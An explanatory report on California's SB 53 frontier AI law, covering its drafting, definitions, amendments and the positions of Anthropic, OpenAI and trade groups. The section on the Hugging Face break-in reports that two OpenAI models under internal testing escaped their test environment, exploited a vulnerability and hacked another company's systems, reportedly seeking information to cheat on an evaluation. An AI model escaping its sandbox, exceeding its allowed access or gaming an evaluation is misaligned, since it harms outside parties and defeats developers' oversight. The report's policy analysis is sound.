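# AI companies' positions on California's SB 53 and its whistleblower protections

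## What SB 53 requires and how it became law

California Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, regulates companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The companies must disclose how they manage the risk that a model contributes to a catastrophe, and must report certain incidents to the state. The law also protects some of their employees who report dangers. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, California was the first US state to legislate specifically on advanced AI systems.

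SB 53 does not require models to meet a safety standard before release, and it does not require a license or an outside audit. Wiener's earlier bill, which Newsom rejected, would have gone much further. SB 53 is easiest to understand as what was still possible after that rejection.

### SB 1047 and the veto

The earlier bill, SB 1047 of 2024, covered models that took 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025), before training such a model a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, the ability to shut the whole system down and reasonable measures against critical harm. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have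 checked compliance. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have written guidance and could have changed which models the law covered. Penalties would have run up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for repeat offenses, so a developer at the threshold could have paid about $10 million for a first offense.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by singling out the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous or worse. He also objected that it ignored where people used a system and held large models to stringent standards even for basic functions. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, which he thought the bill lacked. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait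 for a major catastrophe, and he thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

The complaint about size did not stop Newsom from signing SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the previous bill. In the law's findings, the Legislature acknowledged that less advanced models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation may then be necessary. The two bills differed in how much they demanded of companies above the threshold, and Wiener could now point to an expert report that Newsom had commissioned.

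### From a whistleblower bill to a transparency law

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025 and described its principles as "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify.'" The group reasoned that AI companies know the most about what their models can do, so the state can let them design their own safety practices, provided that they disclose enough for others to check. As a warning, it cited the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. It also recommended that the law require developers to report incidents and let users report them voluntarily, and that lawmakers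 remain able to revise any threshold or replace the measure it is based on. The group did not endorse any particular bill.

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and the Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May, according to the legislative history in Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025). At that stage it was a modest bill with two main subjects, both familiar from SB 1047. It would protect whistleblowers at AI companies and advance CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that would give startups and academic researchers free or cheap computing power.

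On 8 July, three weeks after the Working Group reported, Wiener rewrote the bill to focus on transparency. He announced the amendments the next day in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). They would require the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with redactions to protect intellectual property, and to report the most serious incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. Wiener argued that the bill only wrote into law what leading developers had already promised voluntarily, and so would hold all of them to the same requirements.

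Three more rounds of amendments followed. The last, on 5 September, narrowed the bill and produced the text that went to a vote. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 late in the evening of 12 September. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) shows that the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on 13 September by 29 to 8. No senator had voted against the short bill in May.

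The bill reached Newsom on 23 September, and he signed it six days later. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, quotes his signing statement, in which he presented the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, except for CalCompute, which must wait until the Legislature funds it.

### Whom and what the law covers

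SB 53 imposes obligations only on companies that fall within its definitions. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), first defines a "foundation model" as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

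A **frontier developer** is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, so the law can cover a company before it finishes its first one. A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

These numbers may become outdated. The committee's analysis notes that as training becomes more efficient, it may take less computing power to produce a model capable of catastrophic harm. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must therefore recommend each year whether to change the definitions, though only the Legislature can change them.

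**Catastrophic risk** means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from a model repeating information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

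A **critical safety incident** is any one of four events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model and the loss of control causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

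Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has been harmed. The theft of a model's weights would not be a critical safety incident if nobody was hurt, even if it raised concerns about later harm.

### What developers must do

The law's heaviest duty applies only to large frontier developers, which must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company judges a model capable of posing a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the dangers of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

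The Legislature prescribed the topics a framework must cover and left the content to the companies, which is why the committee called the bill "very light-touch". The Attorney General can still sue a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. This gives companies an incentive to write in generalities, because committing to precise thresholds and tests gives the state more to enforce.

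Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and any other steps they took under the framework. A system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a model, satisfies the requirement if it contains this information. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions in general terms and keep the full text for five years.

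Developers must publish a transparency report only when they release a model, and a company may use a powerful model in-house for months before that. Large developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose in writing. These summaries are confidential.

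All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency. Members of the public can also report incidents to OES. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the public will see only anonymized totals, in yearly reports that OES must produce from 1 January 2027. OES may designate federal rules that are at least roughly as strict, which a developer can then follow instead to meet its incident-reporting duty.

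SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they comply with their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can seek it.

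### Two developers compared

Suppose two independent companies have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. One had revenue of $300 million last year, and the other had $5 billion.

| Duty | Developer with $300 million | Developer with $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes, with a yearly review |
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes, basic facts only | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments and their results |
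| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Yes | Yes |
| Send OES summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Avoid materially misleading statements | Yes, about catastrophic risk and its management | Yes, and also about compliance with its framework |
| Respect the whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes, with additional duties |
| Civil penalty for breaking the disclosure rules | None in SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |

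The penalty clause, in the bottom row, names only large frontier developers, although the smaller company also has legal duties, including reporting a deadly incident. If it did not report one, the Attorney General would have to look for a remedy in another law. For the larger company, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.02 percent of a year's revenue. The fine seems unlikely to deter a company of that size, though a public lawsuit by the state over AI safety might.

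The smaller company becomes a large frontier developer next January if its revenue rises above $500 million this year. If a big corporation buys it, the parent's revenue also counts toward the $500 million.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

California is just beginning to implement SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, treats as undecided which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should triage incident information. It concludes that the state still needs a stronger system for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Some of the writers are close to the subject, including Cuéllar, who co-led the Working Group and now works at Anthropic, and Michael Chen, who now works at OES.

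Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September 2026 to prepare stricter rules, after a series of incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as a revival of parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. SB 53 currently does not require a developer to report such an escape if nobody is hurt and the damage stays below $1 billion, unless the model also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

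The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They include baseline safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to limit AI systems that design their own successors. None of this is law yet. Newsom has signed two bills on AI auditing, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). One bill's criteria for approving auditors are due in May 2027, and the other's register of auditors starts in 2029.

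## Anthropic's endorsement and OpenAI's request for equivalence

In late summer 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both said they preferred federal rules to state ones. Anthropic still concluded that California should pass SB 53. OpenAI asked the governor to let companies meet the state's requirements by signing up to rules set outside California. A year later, after its models had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI wanted SB 53 to be stricter.

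### Anthropic's case for the bill

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last amendments and ten days after an Assembly committee had made some of the deepest cuts to the bill. Anthropic (2025) praised the bill for requiring disclosure where SB 1047 had imposed "prescriptive technical mandates". Anthropic already published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it evaluates and reduces risks as its models improve, and released system cards with its models. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches, so the bill would mostly require what these companies already did.

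Anthropic argued that a law was needed even though the leading companies were already doing this, because competition would give them a growing incentive to cut back on safety work and disclosure as models became more powerful. If the law bound all of them, none could gain an advantage by withholding information. This is a good argument for mandatory publication, but it only partly supports SB 53, because companies write their own frameworks. A company under competitive pressure must keep publishing, but it can rewrite its framework to promise less if it publishes a justification.

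Anthropic would have preferred federal rules, but it wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, reported that the company later urged Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk.

Anthropic already did most of what SB 53 requires, which left its endorsement open to suspicion. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the company they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that startups were among its most important customers and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. His reply addresses most of the complaint about startups, but the law could still have cost Anthropic's large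 rivals more than it cost Anthropic. Any such advantage was probably small, since most of those rivals also published safety policies, though less consistently.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 with three reservations. It called the threshold of 10^26 operations an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. It thought developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

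On the second and third points, the bill had been closer to Anthropic's wishes in July. The draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed that month required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to disclose how much access outside testers had before a model's release. The enacted law requires summaries. The July draft also let the Attorney General redefine by regulation which developers the law covered. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed removing that power among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Anthropic was therefore asking for a provision that legislators had just removed, and it endorsed the bill without it.

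### Most Claude models fall below the threshold

The first reservation turned out to apply to Anthropic itself. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) opened with the figure.

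A difference in counting does not seem to explain it. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the company's figure includes training after the first run, as SB 53's threshold does. But "most" allows for some models above the threshold, and the statement does not establish whether any particular model is above it.

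A single frontier model is enough to bring a company under SB 53, so the law covers Anthropic even though some of its models are below the threshold. But the framework only has to cover frontier models, and only the release of a frontier model triggers a transparency report. For incidents involving other models, the California Legislature only "encouraged" developers to report. A company could therefore release a highly capable model that used 9 × 10^25 operations without publishing a transparency report under SB 53. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, so the public may lose little for now, but Anthropic said competition could erode this kind of voluntary practice.

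Outside estimates also suggest that the threshold covers few models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites the research group Epoch AI, which as of May 2026 tracked three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The European Union applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models from 10^25. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's June 2026 proposals for federal law, also used 10^25. The proposals would cover developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

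### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, about a month after Wiener had expanded SB 53. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), never names the bill. Lehane asked California to consider frontier developers compliant with state requirements if they "sign onto a parallel regulatory framework", such as the EU Code of Practice, or enter a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. The EU Code is voluntary, and developers of general-purpose models can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The federal agency Lehane had in mind was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

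Lehane's proposal was a form of what lawyers call deemed compliance, in which the state treats a company as meeting one set of rules because of its standing under another. His wording was generous to the companies because signing a single agreement would qualify them, whether or not they then followed it. OpenAI had already committed to working with CAISI and had announced the week before that it would sign the EU Code, so it would have met Lehane's terms before California's law existed.

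Signatories to the EU Code must write a safety framework, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents. According to CSIS, the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law, and the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that SB 53 lacks. But if California had accepted the Code in place of SB 53, it would have lost some public disclosure and control over enforcement. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that the Code does not require companies to publish their frameworks and model cards in full. Incident reports would have gone to European authorities, and California's Attorney General could not have sued over a broken commitment.

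A CAISI agreement is much narrower. It would have provided for testing by government experts with access to sensitive national security information, which SB 53 does not. Lehane argued that a state could not do such testing, and he was probably right. But a testing agreement does not oblige a company to publish a safety framework or to tell California about an accident. By mid-2026 CAISI had testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so under Lehane's proposal all five could have claimed compliance on that basis alone.

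OpenAI's case against duplication is still worth considering, because a company that must describe the same risk assessment in several formats and on several timetables does extra work that doesn't make anyone safer. In a summary it posted the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork drawn from some 1,000 state bills could slow innovation without improving safety. It added that Chinese developers were unlikely to obey state laws and would gain if their American competitors had to. It also compared the danger to the effects of the California Environmental Quality Act, which it blamed for making housing much harder to build.

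OpenAI also asked the state to spare startups, which could not absorb compliance costs as large firms could. That is a reason to exempt small companies, but not OpenAI. The final bill imposed only basic duties on companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

The most detailed criticism came from *The Safe Harbor Trap*, an essay by the blogger nomadsvagabonds, which distinguishes harmonization from substitution. Governments harmonize their rules when they agree on definitions and cut duplicate paperwork while each keeps its power to enforce. Under substitution, one government gives up that power. Several of the essay's quotations do not match the letter, but it is right about the central request, in which Lehane asked for substitution while using the language of harmonization.

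Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, doubted the company's sincerity. In comments quoted by Transformer, he complained that OpenAI had never laid out coherent principles for federal AI regulation and said he suspected it really wanted to "make the number of bills go down". The letter is consistent with that suspicion, but a company could honestly prefer federal rules before working out what they should contain.

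### What the law granted

SB 53 does contain an equivalence clause, in section 22757.13(h) to (j), but it gives companies far less than Lehane wanted. It works in four steps:

1. The Office of Emergency Services (OES) may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
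2. A developer that wants to follow the federal rule instead declares this to OES.
3. California then deems the developer compliant with the incident-reporting section, but only to the extent that it actually meets the federal standard. If it falls short, it violates the California law.
4. If the federal rule stops meeting the conditions, OES must revoke the designation.

The EU Code cannot qualify because it is not federal. A CAISI testing agreement does not appear to be a law, regulation or guidance document, and if it has no rules on incident reporting, OES would have nothing in it to designate. Even a federal document that fully qualified would replace only SB 53's incident reporting requirement. The developer would still have to provide its framework, transparency reports and summaries of risk from internal use.

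If Congress required developers to report the same incidents to a federal agency within ten days, OES could designate that law, and developers could then report to the federal agency instead of California. California could still seek a penalty from a large developer that took twenty days to report. This arrangement is close to what the critics meant by harmonization.

The California Legislature made some smaller allowances for other governments' rules. Companies must explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards, so they can use work they have done for the EU Code. SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a testing agreement counts as such a contract and requires secrecy, it might override a particular disclosure requirement, but the rest of the law would still apply.

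OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the models exploited a security vulnerability and were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI itself disclosed the hack. Politico reported that it fell outside California's disclosure rules, and *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Wiener considered this a mistake.

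The hack does not fit neatly into any of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident. The clauses on model weights and loss of control require death or injury, and reports of the hack mention neither. They also mention no damage close to the scale of a catastrophic risk.

The remaining clause covers deception, and one could argue that it applied. The models did get past OpenAI's controls, and although the clause excludes tests designed to make a model deceive someone, a test of how well a model performs a task is not necessarily one of those. But breaking out through a software flaw is not obviously deception, and a developer could also dispute that the hack showed the increase in catastrophic risk that the clause requires. A company's lawyers could easily have concluded that it did not have to report the incident.

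The answer might well have been different under the July 2025 draft. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft's definition of a critical safety incident included loss of control causing "damage to rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. If the hack cost Hugging Face money, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that this clause did not apply. The draft's deception clause also did not require materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition covered incidents with any foundation model of a large developer, so it would not have mattered how much computing power had gone into the two models.

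Legislators had reasons to narrow the definition. Without a minimum, a company might have to report trivial losses, and officials could miss a serious warning among them. But legislators could have set a modest dollar minimum. Instead, they removed property damage from the clause altogether, so companies didn't have to report losses that were more than trivial but less than a billion dollars, including those from the first widely known escape.

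### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to amend SB 53 in a LinkedIn post. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the main request, which was that developers be required to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, so that models could not circumvent a company's internal controls.

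The definition describes the Hugging Face hack almost exactly, and it applies even if nobody is hurt. But it would not cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's work, or one that damaged another company's systems without reaching confidential data. The quoted passage requires monitoring but does not mention reporting. Unless California also changed the incident definition, a developer could detect its model breaking into another company's systems and still have no duty to tell the state.

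Accounts differ on OpenAI's earlier position, so it is unclear how far the company had moved. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that it had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. The Next Web reported that it had fiercely opposed SB 1047, but described its stance on SB 53 both as opposition and as a lack of support before the signing. The letter to Newsom supports at least the claim that OpenAI wanted a way around state requirements. By August 2026, it had backed laws in New York and Illinois that The Next Web described as stronger than California's. It still wanted a national standard in the long term, but now expected states to adopt compatible rules first while Congress argued, a strategy it called "reverse federalism". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, thought this sounded like normal federalism. He found OpenAI's statement about supporting the law "a little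 funny" given its behavior in 2025, but he welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers.

Others looked for a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specializes in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that expensive monitoring could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer companies. He also thought the protections might be necessary, and saw no contradiction between these views. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused great cost and delays to its research. The size of the moat would depend on which companies the rule covered. If it applied only to large frontier developers, a startup would not have to comply until its revenue passed $500 million. If it applied to every frontier developer, it could burden a newer company that had raised enough money to train a frontier model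 but had little revenue.

Pranav Dixit of Business Insider offered a more cynical reading, in which OpenAI advertises how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then takes credit for slowing them down. Brundage objected to the industry's record, writing in the Guardian that "you can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails". He noted that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

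The timing supports the view that OpenAI was reacting to events. On 3 August, the chief executive of Hugging Face had called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose such hacks. OpenAI made its request eighteen days later, which was late to ask for an amendment because California's legislative session was almost over. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor models in training if the state did not require it.

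In September, OpenAI backed four more state bills, the Washington Examiner reported in *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Two concerned independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, one would protect children who use companion chatbots, and one would require AI models to follow federal screening standards against biological threats. The last bill uses a federal standard, as Lehane had wanted in 2025, but would make it binding under state law.

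## Trade groups, other companies and the amendments of 2025

Trade associations led the opposition to SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the bill's registered supporters and opponents on 11 September 2025, and Anthropic was the only frontier model developer on either side. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI were not on the list.

### Registered opponents

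Five organizations opposed the bill outright: Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Los Angeles County Business Federation and the Business Software Alliance (which the committee listed as the Business Software Association). Four others took the position "oppose unless amended", meaning they would drop their opposition if Wiener made certain changes. They were the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet and the Insights Association.

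In July only Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group had opposed the bill outright, so the list of opponents grew while the bill got weaker. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments. Even so, far fewer groups opposed SB 53 than SB 1047, which had 165 companies and organizations against it, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet.

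It is hard to tell from the list what any particular company wanted. TechNet represents AI companies, but an association has to take positions its members can accept. In July the CalChamber coalition acknowledged "competing viewpoints in industry" and warned legislators against giving some companies an advantage over others.

Chamber of Progress had the broadest objections. It argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was so vague that regulators and whistleblowers could interpret it as they liked. It also argued that companies would have to plan for every conceivable misuse, which might push AI development out of California. The bill did not require such exhaustive planning, since companies would choose their own tests and thresholds. The group also criticized a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, although the July text measured computing operations rather than cost. The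 Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) was still reprinting these arguments on 12 September, a week after the bill's final rewrite.

### What CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet wanted

The most useful criticism came from CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet, which set out their objections in July and jointly wrote again in September.

They mainly complained that the bill regulated companies by size rather than models by risk. They had some support from the Working Group, which cautioned against thresholds based on the developer. Small companies can build risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, and a size test may cover large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

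The groups' criticism of the revenue threshold is fair but overstated. They wrote that the September bill covered models only if the developer earned at least $500 million a year, but smaller frontier developers would also have to report incidents and publish basic transparency reports. Dropping the revenue test would not necessarily have brought DeepSeek under the bill either, since it was known for training capable models with comparatively little computing power. A risk-based test would also require a way to measure risk. In July the coalition suggested that the bill might anticipate national or international benchmarks for model capabilities, but companies can't use benchmarks that haven't been written to check whether the law covers them.

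The groups also wanted the law to exclude models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified. If a developer publishes a model's weights and another company retrains the model and removes its safeguards, the original developer may have no way of knowing what the modified model does or of reporting an incident within 15 days. The enacted law does not settle this clearly. It excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute, but a retrained model could well be the main cause of the harm.

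In July the coalition objected to having to describe cybersecurity practices "in specific detail", which it compared to a bank posting the locations of its security cameras online. The final bill dropped that phrase. In September the groups objected to the summaries of risk from internal use, which large developers would now send confidentially to OES. They thought a report every three months was unnecessary and feared that hackers or foreign governments might steal the reports. The security concern is reasonable, since a state office with summaries from every leading developer would be an attractive target. The complaint about timing is weaker, because a company may propose another reasonable schedule.

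They also asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation, lower penalties, more flexibility in reporting incidents, and enforcement focused on material failures rather than paperwork errors. They opposed separate whistleblower rules for the AI industry.

### How the text changed

The table compares the coalition's main requests with the bill as the committee amended it in July and with the enacted law.

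| Request | July text | Enacted law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate by model risk, not company size | Covers developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Full duties above 10^26 operations and $500 million; basic duties for smaller frontier developers | Refused |
| Remove the Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered | Attorney General may change the definition by regulation | Department of Technology recommends changes; only the Legislature can make them | Granted |
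| Exclude models modified by others | No exclusion | Limited exclusion for harm involving other software | Partly granted |
| Require less detail about safety practices | Description "in specific detail" | Description of the company's approach | Granted |
| Narrow and simplify the definitions of danger | Separate definitions of catastrophic risk and dangerous capability | One definition, limited to single incidents, with an exception for public information; extortion and theft remain | Partly granted |
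| Protect sensitive information | Companies publish assessments of risk from internal use | Companies send OES confidential summaries | Partly granted |
| Allow redaction of any confidential or proprietary information | Redaction only for listed reasons, such as trade secrets and security | Same approach | Refused |
| Rely on existing model cards | Separate transparency report with detailed results | System card is enough if it contains the required information | Partly granted |
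| Punish only intentional or reckless false statements | No exception for honest mistakes | Exception for reasonable statements made in good faith | Partly granted |
| Allow more flexibility in incident reports | 15 days | 15 days, but developers may amend a report later | Partly granted |
| Allow 60 days to correct violations | 30 days for a first minor violation | No correction period | Refused |
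| Lower the penalties | Maximums from $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the violation | Maximum of $1 million for any violation | Partly granted |

The cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million is a smaller concession than it appears, because it affects only the most serious violations. Under the amendments in the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a fine could exceed $1 million only if a company repeatedly and knowingly broke the law in a way that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The maximum fine for an accidental and harmless violation, such as publishing a report late, was $10,000, and a company could avoid it the first time by fixing the problem within 30 days.

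The enacted law has neither the lower tiers nor the grace period. It ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, so a court would probably still be lenient about a late report. But leniency is no longer guaranteed, so the coalition had reason to complain in September that a paperwork error could cost $1 million.

The San Francisco Public Press calculated that a $1 million penalty for an incident that killed 50 people would come to $20,000 per life. That calculation is misleading because SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking the law's disclosure rules or the company's own framework, not for the deaths. Victims' families could still sue under other laws.

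Other important changes do not closely match the coalition's requests. Some made the bill stricter but were later removed, so this table also shows the text before the July hearing.

| Provision | Text of 8 July | After the July committee | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | None | $100 million | $500 million |
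| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Following the company's own safety rules | Company must "implement" them | Same, with a ban on misleading statements about compliance | Explicit duty to comply, with penalties |
| Reporting when a model first crosses one of the company's danger thresholds | Not required | Required | Not required |
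| Saying whether the company can promptly shut down its models | Not required | Required | Not specifically required |
| Local regulation of frontier models | Allowed | Allowed | Overridden by state law |

Two of these changes made the final law stricter than the text of 8 July. Lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 50 made the law cover more risks. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had asked Wiener at a hearing where the figure of 100 came from. His communications director, Erik Mebust, later explained, "We had to pick a number." The committee made the change in its July amendments, although the Public Press dated it to September.

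The enacted law's explicit duty to comply matters more. A duty to implement a safety policy arguably includes following it, but without the explicit duty a company could have disputed this in court.

The duty to report when a model crossed a danger threshold would have been valuable because it applied even if no one had been hurt. If a company decided that passing a certain test meant a model could help build a biological weapon, the company would have had to tell the state the first time a model passed. Companies might have responded by setting their thresholds very high, but the state would still have had some warning.

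### Who was behind the amendments

The committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The coalition had objected to the Attorney General's rule-making power, overlapping definitions and the required level of detail, and it got most of what it wanted on all three.

The July committee took its $100 million revenue threshold from Anthropic's proposal for a transparency framework, but it is unclear who asked for the increase to $500 million. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet had not requested a higher threshold, because they objected to using company size at all. The increase helped companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million.

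Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry in late August. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which deliberates in secret on such bills, released an amended version on 29 August. By 5 September legislators had made dozens more additions and deletions. They had changed the bill so much that it had to return to Bauer-Kahan's committee, where each side could call two witnesses for two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill the next day.

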